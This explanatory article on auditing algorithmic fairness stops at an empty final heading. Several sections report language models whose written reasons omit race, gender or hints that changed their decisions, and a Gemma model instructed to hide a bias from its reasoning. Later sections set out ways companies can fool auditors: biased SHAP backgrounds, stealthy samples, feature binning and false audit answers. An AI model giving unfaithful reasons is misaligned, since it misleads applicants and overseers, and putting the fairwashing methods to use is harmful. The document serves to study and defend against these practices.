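An auditor can test more directly whether a model uses gender by swapping the gender words. If changing "Ms." to "Mr." and "she" to "he" changes the prediction from physician to surgeon, then those words affected the prediction, whether through attention, neighbouring words or larger vectors. Pruthi and colleagues' accuracy figures show that their models relied on gender overall, while a swap test would also show which people's predictions depended on it. The test would still miss proxies, such as the name of a women's college, unless the auditor changed those too.

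### Written reasons that leave out race and gender

Large language models, which power chatbots, can generate explanations for their decisions in ordinary sentences. Researchers call a step-by-step explanation a chain of thought. A lender could send a rejected applicant a plausible paragraph about her debts and income, but it might omit a factor that changed the decision.

Turpin and colleagues gave early evidence of this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter on new questions where it was wrong, and gave detailed reasons that never mentioned the order. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

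Another test used questions about social stereotypes. Each question described two people and asked something the text didn't settle, such as which of them was incompetent. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence about what each person was doing or saying. The models sometimes answered according to a stereotype but cited the weak evidence as their reason.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths, and repeated the question 100 times. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the younger candidate, now a man, only 30% of the time. GPT-3.5 cited skills or personal traits in more than 80% of its explanations and age in more than 60%, but it never cited gender.

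They also developed a general test. For each piece of information in a question, it measures how much the model's answers change when a second language model edits that piece, and how often the explanations cite it as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measurements, and a score of 1 means they match closely.

One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks who is incompetent. GPT-4o never gave the men's wealth as a reason for its answers, though wealth had an effect of 0.64 on them. It always cited their tasks at the bake sale, which had an effect of only 0.03. The faithfulness score was −0.34, but the uncertainty was large because the question contained so few pieces of information.

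Some explanations omitted information that had guarded against prejudice instead of causing it. The models usually answered that the question was too ambiguous to call either man incompetent. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help, so the mention of wealth had apparently made them more cautious. Over 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 had the highest average score, 0.75, against 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, GPT-3.5's explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean less discrimination.

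### Hiring with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models that decide whom to interview. They used real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. In this simple setting, the models treated the groups almost equally.

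The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. For Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Removing all mention of diversity from the description of Meta's culture made little difference. Even on anonymised résumés, membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college raised a candidate's chances.

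GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's description and the models answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to give reasons first, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only exceptional candidates. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the reasons, either by searching for related words or by having GPT-4o review them.

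They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, which invited Black and female candidates to interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. On 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never acknowledged this. If the 63 were a random sample of such cases, the true rate of acknowledgement would probably be below 5%.

In one pair, Claude accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé, which described about 20 years of mostly military IT work. Both assessments cited the long experience, the engineering degree and the unpolished format. The experience outweighed the format for Williams, but the format and the lack of experience at modern technology companies counted against interviewing Baker. Someone who read only one of these assessments would have no reason to suspect that the name mattered.

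With access to a model's internals, an auditor can test the cause more directly. Karvonen and Marks compared a model's internal activity on inputs associated with different groups and found a direction u along which the groups differed. They then moved every internal vector v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u measures how far v lies along u. On four open models, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the directions came from different text with explicit clues about race and gender. This suggests that the college affected the decision partly because it signaled the candidate's race, not only because of its prestige.

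Other hiring studies have found disadvantages for different groups. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés for Singapore, in which languages hinted at ethnicity and hobbies at gender. Résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women. Asking the models for reasons didn't reliably reduce the bias and may have increased it in some.

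### Searching for influences that models don't mention

An auditor who tests only race and gender will miss other influences. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect decisions.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of an application, one with the feature strengthened and one with it weakened or removed.
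3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. The program reports the feature if it shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount and appears as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how many of them favoured women or racial and ethnic minorities, usually without saying so. It gives the effects as differences in acceptance rates, in percentage points.

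| Task | Applications | Models that favoured women | Size of effect | Models that favoured minorities | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

The program also found influences that a standard audit might not cover. Three models were more likely to approve loans for people who seemed proficient in English, and two favored formal writing. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate rose by 3.7 percentage points when one added sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. That is a net difference of about 92 approvals in 2,500 applications, but more decisions may have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases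 where the added sentence changed its decision.

Responses from Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details much more often than those from the other models. One race-related feature appeared in 67.5% of Grok's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But Grok's responses sometimes called such details irrelevant to the loan, and the program counts even a dismissal as a mention. The program could therefore fail to flag a model that used race in its decision while its response called race irrelevant. Such a response would mislead an applicant more than one that didn't mention race at all.

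The edits can also change more than the researchers intended. One test of gender turned "Neil" into "Neila", and the model may have reacted to the unusual name. A separate check for such side effects removed 42% of the suggested features, though some flawed edits probably got through. The strict statistical rules also make the program miss small effects.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found an internal feature in two small Gemma models that responded to mentions of Black patients, and also to words about cocaine and prison. They strengthened this feature, without changing the text, while the models judged whether hospital patients might become belligerent. The share judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Strengthening the equivalent feature for white patients had little effect.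 The models' reasoning never mentioned race.

This intervention was artificial, and it may have strengthened the associations with drugs and prison as well as race itself. The prompt also had the models answer yes or no before writing their reasons.

### What written reasons are still good for

Omissions don't make written reasons worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps other models predict its next one. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them about health, income, employment or marketing. Their score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

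score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are 80% accurate without the explanation and 85% accurate with it, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Every model scored between 11% and 36.5%. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models.

On the Adult census data, changing a person's sex or race between the two cases didn't make a misleading explanation more likely, while changing education made it about 1.4 times as likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the important features and weren't particularly concealing social bias. But the test can easily miss a small bias. If sex changes only 3% of decisions, an explanation that omits it will still lead to the right prediction in most cases.

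One of their examples does involve gender. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

Researchers also disagree about how complete an explanation has to be. Barez and colleagues report that when a prompt contained a hint about the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That may be reasonable for arithmetic, where the written steps can matter even if they leave something out, but the omitted influence may be what an auditor checking for discrimination needs to know.

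Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use a model's written reasons for communication and monitoring, but testing them before treating them as explanations. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and found that 21.7% relied on the reasoning to show how a model works or to support a claim about safety, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Unintended omission and deliberate concealment

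Pruthi and colleagues trained their models to produce misleading attention weights. The hiring and loan studies tested models as released and offer no evidence that anyone had trained them to leave race or gender out of their stated reasons. Such an omission becomes part of fairwashing if a company knows the reasons are incomplete and presents them as proof of equal treatment, but it isn't fairwashing by itself.

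Arcuschin and colleagues also tested deliberate concealment, using instructions instead of training. In 40 cases, they told a Gemma model to favour or disfavour a feature and to keep this out of its reasoning. Their program detected 34 of the hidden biases and correctly identified the direction of all 34. It missed the other six because it misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the feature.

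The program compares decisions, so it can expose a hidden influence whether or not anyone intended to hide it. To establish intent, an auditor would need other evidence, such as the instructions the company gave the model, its training records or the company's internal messages. The auditor could also run the original model without the company's instructions to check whether its explanations already omitted the influence.

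Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, propose a remedy for unintended omissions. After the model answers, a second language model deletes from the question any information that the explanation didn't credit. The first model then answers the shortened question from scratch. In the nursing example, the second answer would be based on a description without the candidates' genders. On questions with planted hints, the correlation between what affected the answers and what the explanations credited rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another.

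An auditor could use the same steps as a test. If the decision changes when the details the explanation left out are removed, the original reasons may have been incomplete. The result depends on the second model finding every relevant detail. It might delete "she" but leave in the name of a women's college.

In a swap test, a language model's answer can vary from one run to the next, so the auditor should repeat the original question to see how often the decision changes by chance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that in published audits of emergency triage, swapping a patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions in five commercial models. Some of those changes may be random. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found that a prompt's wording and the position of items in it could also change the outcome, and warns against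 treating an audit that finds no bias as a certificate of fairness.

A model may also show less bias when the comparison between groups is obvious. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the claimants plainly differed only in race or gender, nearly all the models split the money equally, and the average gap between groups was $36 for race and $25 for gender. When the claimants' circumstances also differed, making the comparison less obvious, the gaps rose to $121 and $102. An auditor who puts two matching applications in the same prompt may therefore underestimate the bias that applicants face when the model evaluates them one at a time.

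## Choosing the data and feature encoding an explainer sees

A company can change what an auditor concludes about its model, without changing the model, by choosing which records the explainer uses. SHAP is especially vulnerable to this because its attributions depend on the background data.

Suppose a linear model adds 1 to the score of anyone with a "yes" for a sensitive feature. SHAP multiplies that weight by the difference between the person's value and the background average. If half the background records have a "yes", a person with a "yes" gets an attribution of

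1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

If 80% of the background records have a "yes", the same person gets 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2. Neither the model nor the person's score has changed.

An auditor can detect this by comparing explanations for people from both groups. With the 80% background, someone with a "no" gets 1 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.8, while someone with a "yes" gets 0.2. The difference is still 1, the model's true weight, and in a linear model it is the same for any background.

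### Reweighting the background data

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* describes an attack on a more careful auditor, who already has the model's score for everyone and knows the gap between men's and women's average scores. The company argues that acceptable features such as income explain the gap. To check, the auditor runs SHAP on a sample of women with a sample of men as the background. The attributions add up to the gap between the two samples, so the attribution to sex is the part due to the model's direct use of sex. The company cites privacy and sends full records for only 200 women and 200 men.

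The company picks the women at random but chooses which men to include. This choice can change the attribution for sex when the effect of sex depends on other features. It would make no difference with a linear model, because every man has the same value for sex. Suppose a lender's model gives men with permanent jobs a 0.6 probability of approval and everyone else 0.2. For a woman with a permanent job, SHAP gives sex an attribution of −0.4 if the background contains only men with permanent jobs, but −0.2 if it contains only men with temporary ones. The company could shrink the attribution by sending more men with temporary jobs.

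That would also lower the men's average score, which the auditor could notice. The company therefore gives each man j a weight ωⱼ, his chance of selection in each draw, and chooses the weights that minimise

β × Σ ωⱼφⱼ + λ × W

Here φⱼ is the average attribution to sex when man j is the only background record, and β is the sign (+1 or −1) of the honest attribution, so a lower first term means a smaller attribution. W is the Wasserstein distance between the men's original and reweighted score distributions, which is the smallest average movement of scores that turns one into the other. Shifting weight between two men with the same score adds nothing to W. The program can therefore give more weight to men who have ordinary scores but make sex look unimportant.

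The company tries many values of λ and, for each value, runs the auditor's likely tests on 100 trial samples. One test compares average scores. The other, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. The company discards weights that the tests flag in 10% or more of trials, then keeps the remaining weights with the smallest attribution. The tests flag honest samples about 4% to 5% of the time.

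The researchers ran 46 attacks on neural networks, random forests and boosted trees.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Gap in average scores | Median cut in its attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 0.11 to 0.12 | About 90% |
| Bank marketing | Aged 30 to 60, or not | 0.10 to 0.11 | About 90% |
| Adult | Gender | 0.19 to 0.20 | About 50% |
| Communities and Crime | At least 90% white, or not | 0.50 to 0.54 | About 50% |

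The attributions must still add up to roughly the same gap, so reducing the attribution to sex increases the total attributed to other features. If an unmanipulated explanation attributed 0.10 of a 0.20 gap to sex, cutting that attribution by 50% would move 0.05 to features such as marital status. In a preliminary test on Adult, the researchers tried to shrink the attributions to gender, relationship and marital status together. Two of the three shrank considerably, while the third stayed about the same or grew slightly.

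Laberge and colleagues report that the auditor consistently failed to detect the fraud. This is unsurprising because the company had practiced against the same tests, which compared only scores. The tests would not detect that the 200 men had unusual jobs or ages if their scores were typical. The auditor has the full records for those 200 men and could compare them with another source.

An earlier attack by Baniecki and Biecek (2022) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and slightly alters background records and keeps those that give the smallest attribution. The resulting records can describe unrealistic people. In Laberge and colleagues' comparison, the auditor's tests soon detected the attack on the marketing and communities data. On the Adult data, it cut the attribution by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours.

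Baniecki and colleagues showed in 2021 that someone could manipulate a partial dependence plot by poisoning the data used to compute it. The plot's shape can depend on who is in the data. Suppose an insurer's model predicts 0.30 claims a year for 20-year-olds in cities and 0.10 for everyone else. If half the records come from cities, the plot falls from 0.20 at age 20 to 0.10 at age 50. If only a tenth do, it falls from 0.12 to 0.10 and looks nearly flat.

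### Publishing a favourable sample of decisions

Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) introduced the idea of a stealthy sample in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*. In their scenario, a company publishes some of its real decisions, rather than an explanation, as proof of fairness. Anyone can compute the parity gap from those decisions.

The crude way to cheat is to publish a sample in which men and women have equal approval rates. The lender from earlier sections, which approves 60% of men and 40% of women, could publish data on 50 approved men, 50 rejected men, 50 approved women and 50 rejected women. But this sample would contain too many rejected men, who probably earn less than the average male applicant, and too many approved women, who probably earn more than the average female applicant. An auditor who knew what applicants usually earn might notice.

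The stealthy version fixes the same four numbers, then chooses people within each category so that the whole sample resembles the full dataset as closely as possible. It again minimises a Wasserstein distance, but between people's features instead of their scores.

Fukuchi and colleagues first tested this on a simulated lender with 1,000 applicants, whose incomes were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender approved members of one group if their income exceeded 0.5 and members of the other if it exceeded 0.3, so the groups' approval rates differed by 0.2. The lender published 200 decisions. The auditor used the KS test to compare the incomes in that sample with those in 200 independent records, which listed income and group membership but not decisions. When the published sample had a 60% approval rate in both groups, the gap fell below 0.1 and the tests flagged the sample about 5% of the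 time, the normal rate for an honest sample.

Other approval rates were riskier for this lender to publish. Income and group determined every decision, so the company could change a group's approval rate only by changing the group's incomes in the published data. A lender that decided partly by chance could publish any approval rate between 25% and 95% without being detected. If two women with the same income apply and only one gets a loan, that lender can publish only the approved woman's record.

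The method also worked on real data. For COMPAS, the company published 2,000 of 4,000 records and the auditor held 1,278 others. For Adult, it published 2,000 of 20,000, and the auditor held 18,842. With a suitable approval rate, the published records were about as close to the auditor's as an honest random sample would have been. Fukuchi and colleagues measured this closeness with distances because they found formal tests on many features at once too weak.

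### Moving a dataset until it passes

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* considers a stronger check, in which a supervisory authority compares the full dataset with the sample the company gave its auditor. The auditor wants the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable decisions to be at least 0.8. The company looks for the smallest change to the data that achieves this.

One method reweights existing records while keeping the KL divergence from the original data as small as possible. The lender approves women at 0.67 times the rate of men. To raise this ratio to 0.80, it can increase the weights of approved women and rejected men by 11% and reduce all other weights by 7%. A sample of 50 men and 50 women would then contain about 22 approved women instead of 20, and 28 approved men instead of 30. These counts often vary by three or four by chance, so no test could reliably detect the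 change in a sample of this size.

Another method replaces records with copies of other records. At each step, it chooses the replacement that raises the ratio most per unit of distance moved. Other methods change people's features, or only their recorded group and decision.

The researchers applied seven tests, using KL divergence, Wasserstein distance, the KS test and maximum mean discrepancy. A sample counted as detected if it failed any of them. The table shows the highest ratio among samples that passed all seven. The samples contained 500 and 1,000 records for Adult, and 2,000 and 4,000 for the other six datasets, five of which come from US census surveys and one of which is an artificial dataset about bank fraud.

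| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Moving house | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Companies could reach a ratio of 0.8 undetected on three of the seven datasets. Two of those already had ratios near 0.7. In the bank fraud data, only about 1% of cases were positive, so changing a few records was enough.

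The KL tests were the most useful against samples with altered records. On the employment, coverage and fraud data, they caught every such sample that improved the ratio. Methods that reused whole, unaltered records were much harder to catch. Removing the two tests based on maximum mean discrepancy made almost no difference.

These figures favour the company because it knew the tests and could draw 100 samples at each setting and keep the best. But they also favour the auditor, because a real authority might have to use looser tests. Seven tests at the 5% level would flag up to 30% of honest samples if they were independent.

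The researchers also ran Fukuchi and colleagues' method on Adult. Only 5 of 10,000 samples passed all seven tests, and the best had a ratio of 0.47. The comparison is somewhat unfair because that method is designed to reach a gap of zero and can't be set to target a smaller improvement.

### Binning age and regrouping race

Before SHAP can explain a decision, someone has to choose how to represent each feature. Age can be a number or a range, and race can have eight categories or two. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) show that a company can use this choice to hide a sensitive attribute without retraining its model.

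Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to the probability of approval for each year of age, and the average applicant is 45. A 25-year-old gets a SHAP attribution of 0.01 × (25 − 45) = −0.20 for age. If the company groups everyone under 50 and represents them all by the age of 38, the attribution shrinks to −0.07, provided the average stays at 45. SHAP is now explaining the model's output for a 38-year-old. In a real case from a 2018 census survey of Virginia, sorting age into 12 equal ranges moved age from first to fifth in importance for a person the model predicted to have a low income.

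Hwang and colleagues then wrote a program that searched for the age ranges that made age look least important while keeping fidelity at least as high as with equal ranges. Fidelity is the share of people for whom the attributions still add up to the model's original decision. On the income data it was 89% with two age ranges and 95% with seven, and on data about public health insurance it was between 94% and 97%. Age usually ranked lower under the attack than with equal ranges, but the difference shrank as the number of ranges grew.

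Regrouping race lowered fidelity even less. Putting white and Black people in one category and everyone else in another reduced the importance of race almost to zero on the insurance data, with 98% fidelity. The researchers suspect that being white was a strong signal by itself and that merging the categories diluted it. They also report that age's rank can shift by as many as 20 places, but those shifts come from models retrained on the new encoding.

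The usual alternative to merging categories is a separate yes/no column for each race. This can also hide the importance of race if the company reports each column's attribution separately and none looks large. Hwang and colleagues add the attributions together to measure the total effect of race.

### What an auditor needs to resist this

The most direct defense is for the auditor to draw the sample. In the SHAP audit, the company had already disclosed everyone's score by group. The auditor could number those entries, pick 200 from each group at random and ask for those people's records, which would expose no more personal data than letting the company choose. The auditor could then run each record through the model, which should reproduce the listed score. This check makes it harder for the company to substitute other records. A cryptographic commitment could also fix the dataset before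 the draw.

For SHAP, a fairly small random sample may be enough. The standard software often uses 100 background records. In the opening example, 100 random records from a population that is half "yes" would give an attribution between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95% of the time, far from the manipulated 0.2. Estimating a parity gap takes more data. With approval rates of 60% and 40%, the auditor needs about 185 people per group for a margin of error of 0.10, and about 740 per group for 0.05.

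Fixing the encoding in advance requires no extra people, but the auditor needs people's original values and the code that converts them. For example, a rule might require age in single years and race in the categories used on the application form. The auditor can then check whether the attributions and the average prediction add up to the score the applicant actually received. In the age example, the sum would be 0.13 too high. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data preparation, but they did not test a fixed encoding or any other defence. A company could still train its model on broad age ranges, in which case a low attribution to age might be accurate.

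Random sampling doesn't help if the company has already removed people from the list, so the auditor also needs an independent source of data. Fukuchi and colleagues' simulated lender had to shift each group's cumulative income distribution by at least 0.10 to publish a 60% approval rate for both groups. With about 100 people per group in both the published and reference samples, the KS test at the 5% level detects only differences above about 0.19, and unlimited reference data would lower that threshold only to 0.14. The threshold reaches 0.10 when both samples contain about 370 people per group, or when the company publishes about 185 per group and the reference data are unlimited. The auditor therefore needs a larger sample from the company as well as more reference data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* also recommends larger samples, several different tests and, where possible, access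 to the full dataset.

The independent records must also cover the same group of people as the lender's records. A census covers residents, not loan applicants, so even an honest lender's records could differ from it. If a lender decides partly by chance, comparing incomes won't reveal which decisions it left out. The auditor would need some of the decisions from another source, such as letters collected from applicants.

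## Giving the auditor different answers from those customers get

A lender can also leave its records unchanged and use a different model to answer the auditor. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Scaffolding works this way too, but a company using it has to guess from the data in each query whether it is a test. A company that knows who is asking can send the auditor's queries to a fairer model, however realistic they are.

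### The bouncer problem

A company can mislead ordinary customers in much the same way when it explains its decisions. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour but blames their white shoes. A woman he turns away can see that her shoes are white, but she can't check whether he refuses everyone in white shoes.

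Le Merrer and Trédan require explanations to work as rules: whenever the stated reason applies, the decision must follow. A company can appear to meet even this strict standard in three steps:

1. Its real model decides, using prohibited features such as sex.
2. The company builds a second model that uses only permitted features and makes the same decision about this one applicant.
3. It explains the second model.

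The second step always works. At worst, the company can use a rule that rejects anyone with exactly this applicant's permitted features and approves everyone else. There are usually more natural choices, because half of all possible yes-or-no models give the required answer for her. (Every model has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and one of the two must be right.)

With a decision tree, the company can explain a decision by showing the branch the applicant followed, with the questions about sex removed. Suppose the lender rejects women with more than one missed payment and men with more than four. A woman with three missed payments receives a letter saying the limit is one. A man with three gets a loan and a letter saying the limit is four. The letters contradict each other, but neither reveals the discrimination on its own.

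### How many queries expose a contradiction

Le Merrer and Trédan call two applications an incoherent pair if they have the same permitted features but receive different decisions. They prove that a model has such a pair if and only if it uses prohibited features. Trying every possible application would therefore always expose the company, but there are usually far too many. A shorter search that finds nothing doesn't prove the company is honest.

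To estimate how long a search would take, they trained 30 neural networks on the German credit data and treated four features as prohibited. They took 50 people left out of training, gave them one another's values for these features, and counted how many decisions changed.

| Features swapped | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
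| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Foreign-worker status | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

The last column follows from the middle one, assuming the pairs are independent. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher figures, from 160 to 2,555 pairs, but those correspond to a 99.9% chance, not the 99% they state.

Nobody had designed these networks to discriminate, and strong discrimination is easier to find. Suppose the lender's approval rates of 60% for men and 40% for women arose entirely because it approved some men and rejected otherwise identical women. One pair in five would then be incoherent, and testing 21 pairs would give the auditor a 99% chance of finding at least one incoherent pair.

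A regulator could easily send 21 pairs, but a rejected applicant has only her own application, and the company can limit or ban people who send many queries. Applicants can also compare letters. If the letters state complete rules, applicants don't need an exact match, because the approval of any man with two to four missed payments contradicts the woman's letter, whatever he earns. But a lender that discriminates only through a proxy, such as unbroken employment, produces no incoherent pairs. A company that recognises the pairs as a test can also answer them consistently.

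### Documented cases

The best-documented cases of companies giving outsiders altered or faulty data concern social media and advertising. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search for scam ads in its public ad library. According to Reuters, Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads it found, so the regulators saw fewer of them.

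*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* cites a September 2021 *Washington Post* report about errors in data that Facebook had given to researchers. The errors undermined academic work, but the newspaper described them as a mistake. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* cites the European Commission's 2025 announcement of a preliminary finding that TikTok's ad repository breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Neither case shows a company passing a discrimination audit with false answers.

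### The most believable lie

A company can pass an audit by changing only a few answers. Suppose an auditor sends a lender applications from 200 men and 200 women and accepts a gap of up to 0.05 between their approval rates. If the lender's real answers show a gap of 0.20, it needs to change 0.15 × 200 = 30 of the 400 answers. If the gap is 0.01 above the limit, it needs to change two.

The company also wants its answers to look honest. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* describes its best lie as the fair model closest to its real one:

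best lie = the model h in F that minimises d(h, real model)

F is the set of models with no parity gap, and d measures how much two models' answers differ. Tools for repairing unfair models solve the same problem, so a company can use them to prepare false answers for the auditor while still giving customers the unfair model's answers.

To spot the lie, the auditor needs some idea of what honest answers would look like. Let H be the set of models the auditor would find believable. If the company knows H, it can always appear both fair and honest by answering as a fair model in H would. H must contain at least one fair model, because otherwise the auditor could conclude that the company was unfair without asking it anything.

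For example, suppose the auditor has 1,000 applications, half of them from women, with independent judgements about which ones deserve approval. The auditor allows up to 150 answers to differ from these judgements. The answers from the lender's real model differ in 120 cases and have a gap of 0.20, so the lender has to change 100 answers to close it.

If the lender has seen the judgements, it can start by correcting its own errors in the answers it gives the auditor. Suppose 60 of the 120 disagreements are about men it wrongly approves or women it wrongly rejects. If it corrects those 60 and changes 40 answers that matched the judgements, the total falls from 120 to 100, so the false answers look more accurate than the real ones.

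If the judgements are secret, the lender can't tell which changes will disagree with them. When it changes answers without regard to whether they were right, about 88% of the changes create a disagreement and 12% remove one, so each change adds 0.76 disagreements on average. The lender can make about 39 changes before it reaches the limit, which lowers the gap only to about 0.12. It could hide somewhat more by changing borderline decisions, where its model is more often wrong.

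The researchers also derive the probability of catching the best lie when the judgements are secret. Let δ be the distance from the auditor's judgements to the nearest set of answers with no gap, τ the distance the auditor tolerates, and n the number of records. After correcting a sign, the formula is

P = 1 − (1/Wₙ) × [ ∫ sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ)(1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2) ]

The integral runs from 0 to arccos(δ/τ), and Wₙ is the same integral up to π/2. The published formula has a minus sign before the last term, which gives an impossible probability of 1.16 when n = 2 and δ/τ = 0.5. The corrected value is 0.06. If the auditor's own judgements have no gap, δ is zero and the auditor never detects the lie. With 1,000 records, the chance of detection is about 53% when δ/τ = 0.05 and 98% when it is 0.1.

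Those chances of catching a lie are probably too high, because the formula assumes that the company's real model is equally likely to be anywhere within the auditor's limit. When n is large, nearly all the models within the limit are very close to it, so even a small lie usually crosses the limit. A real lender's model could be much further inside, where a small lie might not cross it.

The researchers tested models that predicted employment from census data and others that classified photographs of celebrities. Companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, which was usually the model's entire gap. The researchers then set the limit at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained, and increased the number of records from 100 to 5,000. For models that recognised smiles, the amount a company could hide fell to zero. In the other three cases, companies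 could still hide some unfairness even with the largest samples. Smiles are easier to classify, so the auditor can set a tighter limit. But a limit based on the most accurate model could also lead the auditor to accuse an honest company whose model is less accurate.

### Comparing the audit interface with customers' decisions

An auditor without outside information can't expose false answers that are consistent with each other, however many queries the auditor sends. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* proposes checking the answers from the company's official audit interface for disagreements with a source that the company can't tailor to the auditor, such as its public website.

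The two sources may record different information. In the paper's hiring example, the audit interface has a field for gender but the public application form doesn't, so the auditor guesses gender from the last letter of a first name. This works for 94.2% of the French names tested. More generally, if p is the accuracy of the matching and the company falsifies a share γ of the answers, the expected rate of mismatches is

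γ × p + (1 − γ) × (1 − p)

Suppose the lender wants to raise the ratio of women's to men's approval rates from 0.67 to 0.80. It has to tell the auditor that it approves 40 of the 300 women it actually rejects. The auditor collects 127 rejection letters from women and submits the same applications through the audit interface. If p is 0.942, an honest lender would produce about 7 mismatches, and this lender would produce about 22.

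An auditor who accepts up to 12 mismatches would catch this lender about 99% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one less than 5% of the time. If the auditor chose 127 applicants at random from all 1,000, the chance of catching the lender would fall to about 40%, because most of those chosen would be people whose answers the lender had no reason to change.

The paper reports a 70% chance of detection on the Adult data with 127 comparisons in a total budget of 750 queries. The simulated company had changed 32% of women's unfavourable predictions. But for those values, the paper's own formula gives about 43 mismatches, compared with 7 for an honest company, so detection would be almost certain. The 70% figure therefore seems to come from a different calculation.

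The auditor has to measure the accuracy of the matching without the company's help. If the lender persuaded the auditor that p was only 0.82, 22 mismatches would look normal. The company also mustn't recognise the auditor's visits to its public website, so the researchers suggest changing internet addresses and imitating ordinary users. The auditor could be dishonest too. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines audits in which the company works through a colluding auditor.

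### Hiding which answers count

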